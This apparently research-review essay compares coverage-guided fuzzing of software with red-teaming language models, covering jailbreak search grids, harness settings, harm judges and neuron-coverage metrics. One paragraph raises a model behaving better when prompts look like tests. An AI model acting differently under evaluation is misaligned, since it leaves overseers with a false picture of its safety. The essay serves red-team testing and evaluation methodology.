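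People helped most when they could understand what a program was for. One program takes pizza orders and expects the crust first, then the cheese, then the toppings. The automatic tools covered 19% of it and the workers covered 52%. On a small database with commands resembling database queries, the tools covered 12% and the workers 56%. But in one group of programs, which needed technical knowledge and had no obvious everyday meaning, adding people to the fuzzer left median coverage at 17%, while adding symbolic execution raised it to 42%.

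The workers' results also varied widely. The best worker completed 67 tasks and contributed to 28 crashes, including eight that the automatic tools had missed. The average worker contributed to 0.1 crashes that the tools had missed. The professionals barely changed the overall figures, which isn't surprising since there were only five of them and they tried 23 programs. They found one bug without the fuzzer's help, by creating a variable with a blank name. Judging by emails the researchers received, the more technically minded workers got frustrated and gave up sooner, so an interface that suits beginners may not suit experts.

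The programs suited this approach unusually well. DARPA had commissioned them for the competition, each had at least one known vulnerability, and the researchers kept only those that people could operate by typing text. The approach may work less well on programs that read formats such as video, because few crowdworkers could write a useful video file by hand.

### Changing what counts as progress

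Sometimes a fuzzer is stuck because its coverage measure doesn't register its progress. In the grid program from the previous section, a run that brings the robot within one step of the beacon covers the same edges as a run in which the robot barely moves. Supplying an input would help once, but the fuzzer would still discard most of the improvements it made to that input. A person can instead change the coverage measure so that it registers this progress.

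*Ijon* (2020) introduced a way to do this with annotations, usually of one line, that a person adds to the program's source code. For the robot, the line would go at the start of the function that prints the signal:

```
IJON_SET(hash_ints(x, y))
```

It combines the two coordinates into one number and marks that number as covered. The fuzzer then treats each new square like a new edge. This is state coverage limited to the two variables the person thinks are important. It ignores the time of day and everything else in memory.

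The best-known example is the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, in which the player mostly has to run and jump to the right until the level ends. The researchers modified the game to read its button presses from the fuzzer's input. Much the same code runs wherever Mario is standing, so edge coverage soon stops rising. Another annotation fixes this:

```
IJON_MAX(y, x)
```

Here, *y* is Mario's height and *x* is how far he has traveled. The fuzzer keeps an input if it takes Mario further than any earlier input did at the same height. If the fuzzer recorded distance alone, it could be left with only inputs that end at the edge of a pit. With a separate record for each height, it can also keep an input that has Mario in mid-air, which may be the one that clears the pit. In an area 100 squares wide and 100 high, this takes only 100 records, compared with 10,000 if the fuzzer saved every position.

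*SandPuppy*, by Paliath, Trickel and colleagues, compares results on all 32 Mario levels, with three runs on each. Given up to 200 hours, ordinary AFL completed four levels at least once but none in all three runs. IJON, with its annotations, completed 28. One of the four it missed is impossible in the modified game because Mario can't use a spring he needs.

IJON's method later became part of AFL++. The documentation for *afl 0.18.1*, a package for fuzzing programs written in Rust, demonstrates the method on a maze of 31 by 31 squares.

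The drawback is that someone has to read the source code and know which variables to choose. Paliath and colleagues tried to automate this step with a system called SandPuppy:

1. SandPuppy fuzzes the program for an hour and records every value that each whole-number variable takes.
2. It throws out variables that never change or that only switch between 0 and 1, since edge coverage usually captures those already.
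3. It sorts useful variables by how they behave. A variable that keeps rising is probably a counter. Two variables that change equally often, within a few lines of each other, may be a pair of coordinates.
4. It builds several versions of the program, each with a different kind of annotation, and fuzzes them side by side while they exchange inputs.

On the programs the researchers checked, SandPuppy picked out every variable that IJON's human experts had chosen. It completed 30 of the 32 Mario levels, including two that IJON had missed. Paliath and colleagues attribute those two to the exchange of inputs, which let a version with a simple strategy finish what another had started. Human annotations clearly weren't essential, but the two-level difference doesn't show that automatic ones are better, because the researchers seem to have taken IJON's results from the earlier work.

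SandPuppy's results on libtpms, which imitates a computer's security chip in software, depend heavily on what counts as a different sequence of commands. SandPuppy produced 119,278 different sequences, while the best of four other fuzzers produced 3,379. Those figures count the same commands with different data sizes as different sequences. Ignoring size reduces the totals to 2,998 and 2,706, and SandPuppy's advantage shrinks from a factor of 35 to about 11%.

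The best annotation also varied from program to program. Rewarding new orderings of values was by far the most useful method on libtpms. On the image library libpng, coverage was 34.5% without that method and 31.8% when it was the only one used. SandPuppy still required some human judgment, because the researchers set its thresholds by hand after experimenting with libtpms and some of their own test programs.

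In a test on PcapPlusPlus, a library for handling network traffic, SandPuppy found 10 of 11 previously unknown bugs. Plain AFL found three, and the best of the other fuzzers found nine. One of the two bugs that only SandPuppy found was in code that every fuzzer had run. SandPuppy triggered that bug because it was also tracking a variable that held a length.

### Ranking the places where help would open the most code

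HaCRS's workers could pursue any new behavior, and IJON's users had to decide where to put an annotation. Neither system showed an expert with one free day which obstacle to tackle first. An ordinary coverage report doesn't either. It marks the lines the tests missed, but a large project has thousands of them. Bundt and colleagues looked at the ten functions with the most missed lines in FreeType, a library for displaying fonts, and found that an analyst would have to review up to 1,896 lines just to see where the fuzzer was stuck.

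Their alternative, compartment analysis, looks for single points that keep the fuzzer from reaching large amounts of code. It relies on the idea of dominance from compiler design. One block of code *dominates* another if every route from the start of the program to the second block passes through the first. The front door of a house dominates the kitchen if there is no other way in. A compartment is an unreached block together with all the unreached blocks it dominates.

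Consider a font program with this piece of code, which the fuzzer has never entered:

```
if the file is a PFR font:
    read_header()
    read_letters()
    print_warning()
```

Suppose the block has 20 instructions, `read_header` has 300, `read_letters` has 700 and `print_warning` has 50. The program calls the first two functions only from this block, but calls `print_warning` from other places too. The compartment's weight is 20 + 300 + 700 = 1,020. It excludes `print_warning` because the fuzzer could reach that function by another route. The weight is an estimate of how much code the fuzzer could reach if someone got it past this one check. It is an upper limit, since there may be further obstacles inside.

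The full procedure has five steps:

1. Run the fuzzer for several hours and count how often it executes each part of the program.
2. Find the blocks that it has hardly or never run and calculate the weight of each compartment.
3. Sort the compartments from heaviest to lightest.
4. Trace the data behind each blocking check, to see whether it comes from the fuzzer's input or from the harness's fixed settings.
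5. Give the list to a person, who looks for a seed or a change to the harness that will open each compartment.

Here is the top of the list for FreeType.

| Function behind the check | Weight | Times the fuzzer ran the check | File that opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pfr_face_init` | 2,241 | 427,023,610 | Zurich.pfr |
| `pcf_load_font` | 1,242 | 442,315 | courB10.pcf.Z |
| `cid_face_open` | 968 | 4,683,065 | None found |
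| `woff_open_font` | 943 | 8,487 | Fira Code-VF.woff |

The fuzzer had reached the first check 427 million times without passing it. The function's name refers to PFR, a font format, and one PFR file was enough to open the compartment. The analyst didn't have to understand how the format works or write anything.

Bundt and colleagues tested the method on seven programs. In the control trials, AFL++ ran for 24 hours without help. In the others, it ran for 12 hours before the researchers made their changes and 12 hours after. They repeated each version 50 times. The researchers reviewed the compartments themselves, spending about eight hours on the top 20 for each program.

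Coverage rose by at least 10% in six of the seven programs. The largest gain was 94% and the reported median was 13%, although the seven figures give a median of 14%. In five of the programs, 24 hours of fuzzing with this help covered more code than 96 hours without it. Between 14 and 17 of the top 20 compartments, depending on the program, were still closed after 96 hours, so an analyst has little reason to wait before stepping in.

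The experiment shows that eight hours of expert work can increase coverage far more than several extra days of fuzzing. It doesn't show how much of the increase came from the ranking, because no other group of analysts spent the same eight hours with an ordinary coverage report. The reviewers had also designed the method, so they presumably used it better than most people would. Coverage is also only a rough guide to the number of bugs.

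The 94% gain came from PROJ, a library that converts between map projections. It supports 154 of them, and selecting one takes little more than putting its short name in the input, such as "+proj=omerc" for Oblique Mercator. AFL++ still hadn't reached most of them after 96 hours. The analyst could work out the short names from the names of the unreached functions and easily write the inputs.

But the first version of the ranking had missed these functions, because it included only code that the analysis could find a route to. PROJ chooses which function to call while it is running, so the analysis found none in the source code. The researchers then added functions with no known caller to the list, and these displaced 14 of the original top 20.

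The method failed on libjpeg-turbo, a library for JPEG images. The heaviest compartments were in the code that decodes images, and opening them seemed to depend on settings for a mathematical step called the discrete cosine transform. The analyst spent about 16 hours on them, twice the usual time, without increasing coverage. Most security analysts can work out which kind of file to look for from a function name such as `file_tryelf`, which comes from a tool that identifies file types, but names such as `jinit_master_decompress` are much less helpful to someone who isn't an expert on JPEG.

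The weight measures how much code an expert would gain by succeeding, but not the chance of success or the time needed. For example, a compartment of weight 900 that needs a font from the internet is a better use of an afternoon than one of weight 2,000 that needs a specialist.

In Little CMS (lcms), a color management library, two compartments were closed because the harness always used the same default settings. The researchers changed the settings, which opened both compartments, but median coverage fell by 18%, from 3,320 regions of code to 2,732, because the new settings closed off other code that the old ones allowed. Together, the two versions of the harness covered 4,104 regions, 24% more than the original alone.

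So neither group of settings was the right one, and the researchers suggest letting the fuzzer vary such options along with the rest of the input. Red teams also work with fixed settings, such as the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. Testing under new instructions could expose some failures and hide others, so it makes sense to keep the old results alongside the new ones.

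### Finding out why the fuzzer is stuck

An analyst with a ranked list must still work out what kind of obstacle each entry is, which can take a long time. The lead researcher on InsightQL had spent over 260 hours analyzing blockers in three libraries. That work raised coverage of libpng from 39% to 52%, but few developers could spare six or seven weeks for it.

InsightQL is meant to speed up the diagnosis. It starts with a list of blockers from Fuzz Introspector, an existing tool. The analyst opens the source code, right-clicks on the variable in a blocking condition and picks a question from a menu. The first question is whether the fuzzer's input can affect the variable. To answer it, InsightQL traces the data through the source code. If it finds no connection that way, it looks for one by comparing values from actual runs.

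If the input does matter, a second query shows which values the variable has taken so far, and these may suggest a better way to reach the missing value. Otherwise, the analyst uses a third query to find a function that would change the variable but is never called by the harness. In libpng, for instance, the code that turns a color image gray runs only if the harness has first called the function that requests the conversion. The analyst adds the call and restarts the fuzzer.

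Gao and colleagues tried InsightQL on 14 libraries with 295 blockers in total. It could diagnose fewer than half of the blockers, and the researchers removed 29, or about 10% of the total. Coverage rose in six of the libraries. The best result was again on libpng, where line coverage rose from 39.8% to 53.7%. InsightQL identified 17 missing settings there, while the earlier manual work had found six.

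Libpng accounts for 16 of the 29 blockers that the researchers removed, and it was one of the libraries they had studied by hand beforehand. Seven libraries showed no improvement, and InsightQL didn't run on the last one. The evidence that InsightQL is easy to use comes from two co-authors, one of whom is its developer. The other took 29% more time on the queries than the developer did, which is encouraging but is weak evidence of how an outsider would manage.

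InsightQL works best on obstacles that follow a known pattern, and the patterns came from those 260 hours of manual work. The researchers expect each new round of analysis to add more patterns. A red team could build a similar list of reasons its attempts fail. A refusal by the model and a test setup that can't produce the situation call for different responses, just as a missing seed and a missing function call do.

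### Language models in the expert's place

Yu and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on human help in fuzzing, nine of which were surveys. Of the 25 systems they list in detail, 14 have people choose or supply seeds, and 12 have people help prepare the program or its harness before the fuzzer starts. Most also display the results of a run. Very few let a person redirect the fuzzer while it is running, so an analyst who spots a problem usually has to stop the fuzzer, make a change and start again.

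The review also found that research on human help has declined as language models have taken over jobs that researchers once had in mind for experts. Several of the systems it describes do work that closely resembles the examples above:

- ChatAFL uses a language model to extract message formats from published internet standards. When the fuzzer reaches a plateau, the model writes new messages for it to try.
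- G2Fuzz steps in when AFL++ stalls. Its model writes small programs that generate images, audio files or PDFs, which crowdworkers could hardly have typed into a terminal.
- HyLLfuzz describes an unmet condition to a model in ordinary language, and the model proposes an input that satisfies it.
- CKGFuzzer uses a group of AI agents to plan combinations of function calls, write harnesses, repair the ones that don't work and analyze the crashes.

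Anthropic has had a model rank a project's files before searching them for bugs, so the model helped choose where to search as well as doing the search.

Yu and colleagues warn that language models sometimes write harnesses that don't work, produce inputs with too little variety, or invent details. They conclude that models can't yet easily replace an expert's knowledge. But the systems they reviewed date from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since. The case for human experts is weakest where progress depends on specialist knowledge that anyone can look up. The analyst who lost 16 hours to libjpeg-turbo didn't know enough about decoding JPEG images, a subject covered at length in the training data of current models. Giving a model the same ranked list and 16 hours would fairly test how much of this work still needs a person.

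## Why a language model has no fixed set of edges

Every coverage percentage needs a list of things to cover. Call the list *U*, give it a finite number of units, and let *h*(*t*) stand for the units that test *t* hits. The coverage of a group of tests is the share of the list that at least one of them hits:

coverage = |*h*(*t*₁) ∪ *h*(*t*₂) ∪ … ∪ *h*(*t*ₙ)| / |*U*|

In the Avahi report, *U* was the 3,046 lines of code, and the tests hit 2,335 of them. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey by Zhu, Hall and May (1997), defines coverage more generally as any function that takes a program, its specification and a set of tests and returns a number from 0 to 1.

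A coverage figure depends on which units are counted. A lecture from George Mason University uses the example of a bag of jelly beans with six flavors in four colors. Someone who has tasted lemon, pistachio, pear and tangerine has covered 67% of the flavors and 100% of the colors. A taster who looks only at colors will never find out that the apricot beans, which are yellow like the lemon ones, taste terrible.

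In a program, the compiler can produce the list of units from the code. For a language model, the tester has to come up with one. The case against using coverage on language models goes like this:

1. An ordinary language model performs nearly the same operations on every prompt, so a handful of prompts will reach all the code that any prompt would.
2. The possible prompts don't fall into a natural, finite set of groups that could take the place of edges.
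3. Any coverage figure for a model therefore depends on groups that somebody chose.
4. An empty group therefore need not correspond to an untested part of the model.

### The same code runs for every prompt

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The software splits the prompt into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and turns each into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, which multiply them by fixed tables of numbers and mix in information from the other tokens. The last layer produces a score for every possible next token. A question about baking bread and a request for help with fraud go through the same multiplications in the same order. The replies differ because the numbers differ, and edge coverage doesn't record those numbers.

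Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, made this point when they adapted coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks. The code does contain branches, but most of them depend on the size of the tables and not on the input, so a fuzzer such as AFL might find nothing interesting. *DeepXplore* (2017) had already measured the effect. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the Python code for every network in the study, although they never activated more than 34% of a network's internal units. (A longer prompt makes some loops run more often, so AFL's edge counts would change, but they would mostly measure length.)

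The main exception is the mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them, so different prompts can run different parts of the model. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) studies a model with 16 layers of 64 experts, which makes 1,024 combinations of layer and expert. These combinations are much like AFL's table of edges, because they form a finite list that is set by the model's design and takes little effort to record.

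However, this measure of coverage reaches its maximum almost immediately. Suppose the router picks 8 of the 64 experts at random for each token. The probability that a given expert goes unused is 7/8 for one token and (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 630,000, for a 100-token prompt. A single prompt of that length would almost certainly cover all 1,024 combinations. Real routers don't choose at random, so full coverage will take more than one prompt, but developers usually train routers to spread tokens evenly, because otherwise a few experts end up processing most of them.

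In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) checked how evenly different kinds of text are spread across the experts in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They ran about 10 million tokens through it from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal texts and computer code. A few experts specialized strongly in one source, but most received text from each source roughly in proportion to its share of the total. A red team that tested only legal questions would therefore probably still cover most of the experts.

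A test that activates an expert also leaves most of what that expert does untested. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features of the text that best predicted when the router would use it, and sorted them by meaning among about 50 groups. An expert with a single specialty would have all 20 features in one group, while features picked at random would fall into about 16.6 groups. The experts averaged 11.3 groups, so a typical expert handles many unrelated things. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that different subjects use largely different neurons even inside the experts they share.

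A tester could instead record which set of eight experts handled each token. But there are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 experts from 64 in every layer, so nearly every prompt would count as new. Researchers who use routing to compare prompts tend to measure how much each expert contributes. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures* does this, as does *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) for the 256 layer–expert pairs in the Mixtral model. These measurements can show that two prompts resemble each other, but they don't give a tester a fixed list of items to cover.

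### The code around the model

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a payment system. Ordinary code passes messages to the model, runs the tools and controls when the agent stops, and this code does have edges. If no test has run the code that issues refunds, a standard coverage tool will show that refunds are untested. Red teams that test agents should collect this coverage data, since it takes almost no extra work.

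Hui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, fuzzed 16 small multi-agent applications. Their tests ran 94.2% of the statements and took 81.7% of the branches. They reported 61 failures, of which only five were crashes. In one application, an agent told to analyze property listings in Rome analyzed Milan instead. The same lines of code run for either city. In another, which designs workflows, FLARE and three other fuzzers each ran every statement and every branch, yet FLARE reported five failures that were not crashes.

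FLARE adds two lists to look for such failures. A language model reads the application's code and prompts, then lists what each agent might do and the orders in which the agents might act. In one application that makes short videos, the script writer goes first and the director goes last, but the voice actor and the graphic designer can work in either order, so the second list has two sequences. A model also reads the logs and decides which items on the lists each test has covered.

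Hui and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3 Pro in place of GPT-4.1. Statement coverage barely changed, from 94.2% to 94.7%. Coverage of the agents' behaviors fell from 91.4% to 81.6%, while the number of non-crash failures rose from 56 to 67. The second model may have written longer lists, matched the logs more strictly, or both. Anyone who saw only the behavior coverage would have concluded that the second round of testing was less thorough, even though it found more non-crash failures.

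### Software testers choose their units too

Code coverage isn't completely objective either. Zhu and colleagues describe testers who count statements, branches or whole paths through a program, and others who plant faults and count how many the tests catch. *Same Coverage, Less Bloat* (2022) found three kinds of measurement in use among 27 fuzzers: blocks of code, edges, and counts of how often each one ran. In *Be Sensitive and Collaborative*, Wang, Duan and colleagues tried several measures on 221 programs, and none beat all the others. According to *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop*, plain edges often do better than AFL's counts.

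Testers who agree on the unit can still get different numbers. *Fuzzing with Quantitative and Adaptive Hot-Bytes Identification* (2023) compares two fuzzers, Angora and Finch. They report different numbers of edges for the same inputs, so the researchers had to rerun Angora's inputs through Finch's version of each program. Holl, Weiß and Borgolte (2026) examined FuzzBench, a standard service for comparing fuzzers, and found problems at every stage of its analysis that could affect the coverage it reports.

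Coverage depends on someone's choice of what to count in software testing as well as in red-teaming, but the choice is much narrower in software. Once a tester has chosen edges, a compiler can list them all without further judgment, and another tester with the same tools will get the same list. Two red teams that choose "topics" will probably write different lists.

Wang and colleagues also offer a way to compare measures that is useful outside software. One measure is more *sensitive* than another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates, and some pairs that the other doesn't. Paths are more sensitive than edges. Likewise, recording topic and language together is more sensitive than recording only topic. But neither topic nor style is more sensitive than the other. Only topic separates two role-playing prompts about different crimes, and only style separates a blunt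 question from a role-play about the same crime, so a team that has covered 80% of topics can't compare its figure with another team's 80% of styles.

Published measures of coverage vary a lot in what they count. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) counts combinations of policy and language. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts six categories of threat, which six prompts could in principle cover.

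In software, these measures most resemble specification-based coverage, which Zhu and colleagues define as the share of the features in a program's specification that the tests have exercised. Someone has to write that list of features too, and it can have omissions. Software testers have still used such lists for decades, usually alongside measurements of the code. A red team mostly has to work without such measurements.

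### What an empty cell means

A partition divides possible prompts or behaviors into groups called cells. A cell differs from an edge most importantly in what a tester can conclude when no test has hit it. A line of code that has never run has certainly not been tested by running the program.

Suppose a red team has tested prompts about fraud in English but not in Welsh. The chart shows an empty Welsh cell, but not how much that gap matters. Testing it would reveal nothing new if the model processes both languages in the same way, but it could be the worst gap on the chart if the model learned to refuse mainly from English examples.

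A cell can also be empty because of how the testers searched. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into a grid of 625 cells by how indirect the request was and how much authority the speaker claimed. They ran several search methods on gpt-oss-20b, with 15,000 tries each. Their own method filled 227 cells and PAIR, another method, filled 395, so at least 168 of the cells their method left empty could be filled. Judging the two by coverage alone would favor PAIR, even though it found harmful replies in only 73 cells and their method found them in 146.

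A full cell can also be misleading. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) points out that testers trust coverage because they assume that inputs that reach the same code behave alike. Neural networks break this assumption, since a tiny, carefully chosen change to an input can produce a completely different output. Programs sometimes break it too, as in the case of the web server that could divide by zero.

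The argument against transfer therefore shows only that no partition of prompts can give a red team the guarantee a programmer gets from an unreached line of code, except in the code around an agent. But fuzzers also use coverage to decide what to try next, and a partition could help a red team do the same if trying prompts in empty cells turned up more failures than adding prompts to cells already tested.

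### Comparing the two activities part by part

| Part | In fuzzing | In red-teaming | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | A sample input, such as a valid image | A prompt or conversation that got an interesting reply | Yes |
| Mutation | Flipping bits, splicing files | Rewording, translating, changing the scenario | Yes, if the result still makes sense |
| Harness | Glue code and fixed settings | System prompt, tools, language, sampling settings | Yes |
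| Edge | A jump between blocks of code | No built-in equivalent | Only for code around the model |
| Crash | The program stops or a sanitizer reports an error | A harmful reply or action | Only with a judge |
| Repeatability | The same input nearly always takes the same path | The same prompt can get different replies | Only with repeated trials |

Random changes to bytes are a poor way to mutate a prompt. Two of the comparison fuzzers in Hui and colleagues' experiment made such changes, and they often broke the message format so badly that the agents stopped interacting. FLARE keeps the user's task the same and changes the settings around it, such as which model an agent uses. Changing the task would also change what counts as a correct answer, so FLARE would need a new specification for each test. This is less of a problem for red teams when they look for replies that would be unacceptable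 whatever the task.

The harness deserves more attention than red teams might expect. It includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the tools the model can use, the language of the conversation, and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. Five system prompts, three sets of tools, ten languages and two temperatures make 300 harnesses for every prompt. A tester can't run them all but should record which one produced each result. Some failures can occur only under certain harnesses. A model without access to a payment system can't make an unauthorized payment, whatever the prompt, just as no XML file could make up for the options missing from the libxml2 harness.

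Repeatability affects how many attempts a cell needs. If a prompt produces a harmful reply 5% of the time, a tester has to send it 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 1%, it takes 299 tries. One refusal is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is safe, and a chart that marks a cell as covered after a single reply will overstate what the team knows. Programs can vary too. The compression program bzip2 can take two different paths on the same input, according to the paper that compares Angora and Finch. Fuzzing researchers treat this as a nuisance in a few programs, but red teams should expect it from any model that samples its replies.

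### Judging the result

A fuzzer's bug reports are unusually trustworthy. Carlini and colleagues used AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors, to check bugs reported by Anthropic's models. They sent 112 of these bugs to the developers of the Firefox browser, and all were real. AddressSanitizer misses bugs that don't involve memory errors, such as a banking program showing the wrong balance, but testers rarely have to argue about the errors it does report.

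Whether a reply is harmful is a matter of judgment, and small errors in judging add up. Munshi and colleagues had two language models score each reply for ten kinds of harm, then kept the highest score. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless reply 2% of the time in each category, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. In a large grid, false alarms could make a whole region look weak when it isn't. The *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming* study sensibly has experts audit a sample of the results to estimate the false-positive rate.

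Zhu and colleagues note that coverage in software doesn't depend on whether the program gave the right answer, but some red-teaming measures depend on whether attacks succeed. *Jailbreak-Zero* bases coverage on the number of different prompts that succeed for each policy and language, so less safe models score higher, and a perfectly safe model would score zero no matter how thoroughly the team tested it. Munshi and colleagues count a cell in their grid as filled whether or not the reply was harmful. Their search filled 72% of the grid for GPT-5-Mini and found no cell above their threshold for harm. This is much more reassuring than a zero with no record of what the search tried.

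A language model may also act differently when a prompt looks like a test. A library that reads images treats a file the same way whether it came from a fuzzer or a customer, unless someone has written code to tell them apart. A language model can respond to signs of a test without such code, such as an implausible story or an obviously fake company in the prompt. If a model behaves better when it detects these signs, cells full of artificial prompts will look safer than they are, and adding more artificial prompts won't fix that. A team can check for this by sending realistic and obviously artificial versions of the same request and comparing the replies.

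### Five requirements for a substitute

Odena and Goodfellow wanted a coverage measure for neural networks that was fast, worked on many kinds of network, was hard to exhaust, and rewarded partial progress. Human red-teamers need a measure with somewhat different properties, because they have to read the result and decide what to type next.

1. **It should be cheap to compute.** AFL needs three lines of code at each block. Munshi and colleagues need at least four calls to a language model for each prompt: one to place it on the grid, one to get the reply, and two to judge it. That comes to 60,000 calls for a run of 15,000 prompts. A team of ten people writing by hand could easily afford this, but it would slow down an automated attacker.

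2. **It should be stable under rewording.** Replacing "help" with "assist" shouldn't move a prompt to a new cell. A team can test this by paraphrasing a few dozen prompts and counting how many move. Complete stability would be a mistake, though, because a new wording sometimes turns a refusal into a harmful answer, and the record should then show that something changed.

3. **It should predict failures.** Prompts that open new cells should reveal more new failures than the same number of prompts in old cells. Measures can fall short of this while looking sophisticated. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested several measures of activity inside language models, and inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise.

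4. **It should mean something to a person.** A function name such as `pfr_face_init` helps an analyst because it points to a kind of file. A red-teamer who learns that nobody has tried medical questions in Portuguese can start work at once. "Unit 48,213 is inactive" is no help unless someone can explain what activates it.

5. **It should be hard to inflate.** If every new pattern of internal activity counts as progress, almost any prompt will raise the score, as Odena and Goodfellow warned. Broad categories are just as easy to fill, with one lazy prompt each. A team could require several independent attempts, by different people and under more than one harness, before it marks a cell as covered.

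Meeting all five at once is difficult. Topic labels are easy to understand, but testers can easily fill them with shallow tests. Measurements from inside the model don't require anyone to write a list of topics, but a tester may not know what to type to reach a particular unit.

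## Coverage measured inside the model

The closest thing in a language model to an edge in a program is a neuron, one of the numbers that each layer calculates as it processes text. The model's design determines the finite list of neurons, so a tester doesn't have to invent it. Software can read every neuron's value, called its activation, while the model processes a prompt. A red team could record which neurons its prompts have activated, much as AFL keeps a table of edges.

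### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above a chosen threshold. If *N* is the set of neurons, *T* the set of tests, *t* the threshold and *a*ₙ(*x*) the activation of neuron *n* on test *x*, then

neuron coverage = |{*n* in *N* : *a*ₙ(*x*) > *t* for some *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|

Here is a network with four neurons, a threshold of 0.5 and three prompts.

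| Prompt | A | B | C | D | Newly covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | A and C |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | None |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | B |

The prompts cover three of the four neurons, or 75%. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would raise coverage to 100% without any new prompts, because neuron D reached 0.2 on the second prompt.

Measuring coverage in a real language model requires further choices, because each neuron has a separate value for every token. Some researchers average these values over the whole text, and others use only the last token of the prompt. Thresholds vary even more. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses thresholds from 0.1 to 50 for four models whose activations differ in size. Coverage figures for different models therefore can't be compared directly.

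*DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage in 2017 as a replacement for code coverage, and researchers later developed more detailed versions. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues questioned whether neuron coverage was a meaningful measure for testing and argued that raising it need not reveal more faults. Most of this early work was on image classifiers, so it did not show how well the measure would work on language models.

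### A large test on language models

Ren and colleagues studied that question in October 2026. They list six models, from ALBERT with 12 million parameters to LLaMA with 7 billion, but their main results cover only BERT, T5 and Llama-2. The models did four classification tasks (sentiment, news topics, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another), translation and summarization.

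The first experiment tested whether coverage responds to errors. The researchers began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of the set. The noise set contained small changes, such as typos, that left the model's answer the same, while the error set contained similar changes that made the answer wrong. For instance, one model classified a pair of questions correctly when "How" became "Htow" but misclassified the pair when "medicine" became "medicwne".

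Adding either set to the originals raises coverage because the texts are new. If coverage is sensitive to faults, the error set should raise it noticeably more. The table gives the increases for decoder-only models, the type used in most chatbots.

| Measure | What it counts | Increase from noise (points) | Increase from errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | Neurons above the threshold | 1.9 | 4.1 |
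| Multisection coverage, 100 slices | Slices of each neuron's normal range | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | Values above or below the normal range | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation coverage | Values above the normal range | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causal coverage | Links between neurons that the tests reveal | 0.1 | 0.6 |

In encoder-only models, plain neuron coverage rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points, a less promising result than the one in the first row. Averaged over all the measures and model types, noise raised coverage by about 4.6 points and errors raised it by about 4.8. Ren and colleagues report the extra coverage from errors as both 0.32% and 0.28%, and the figures in their table give about 0.23 points. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons where coverage changed, so it is probably real, but it is far too small for a tester to use in choosing which prompts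 to follow up.

Coverage did much better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 varied texts with 5,000 made by repeatedly altering a small sample slightly. They also made a larger set the same way, which a measure of volume alone would rank first. In 26 of 33 cases (11 versions of the measures on three models), coverage was highest for the varied set, followed by the larger repetitive set and then the smaller one. With translation and summarization included, this order held in 44 of 55 cases.

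Coverage also rose with the variety of categories in 30 of 33 cases. On Llama-2, 2,500 texts from one category gave a strong activation coverage of 29%. Adding another 2,500 from the same category raised it only to 33%, while adding 2,500 from a different category raised it to 45%.

Many of the exceptions came from low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.25, BERT had already reached 100% neuron coverage on the repetitive texts, so the varied texts could not raise it further. Others came from a measure based on how much the neurons in a layer vary together. One version of this measure gives different results for the same tests depending on their order.

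### How coverage can track variety and miss faults

The four-neuron network shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the network refuses a request whenever neuron A is more active than neuron C, and prompts 1 and 2 both ask for help with fraud. It refuses the first (0.9 against 0.6) and helps with the second (0.7 against 0.8). The second reply is the kind of failure a red team wants to find, but prompt 2 adds no coverage because A and C were already active. Prompt 3 adds coverage, even though it could be a harmless question that gets a good answer.

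A bug in a program can't cause a crash until the faulty line runs, which is one reason coverage and bugs tend to rise together during a fuzzing run. A language model's failures aren't tied in the same way to neurons that the tests haven't activated, because a failure can come from a slightly different balance among neurons that are active all the time.

Even a weak signal might be useful in a loop that repeats thousands of times, so Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a fuzzer. It started from 1,000 texts, altered them by swapping in synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words, and kept any new version that increased coverage. They then counted how many of 10,000 new texts the models misclassified.

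| Guidance | Texts that caused errors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

With all three measures, the error rate rose from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more errors for the same number of texts. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, which matches none of its results. Neuron coverage alone yielded only 15 more errors than random changes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

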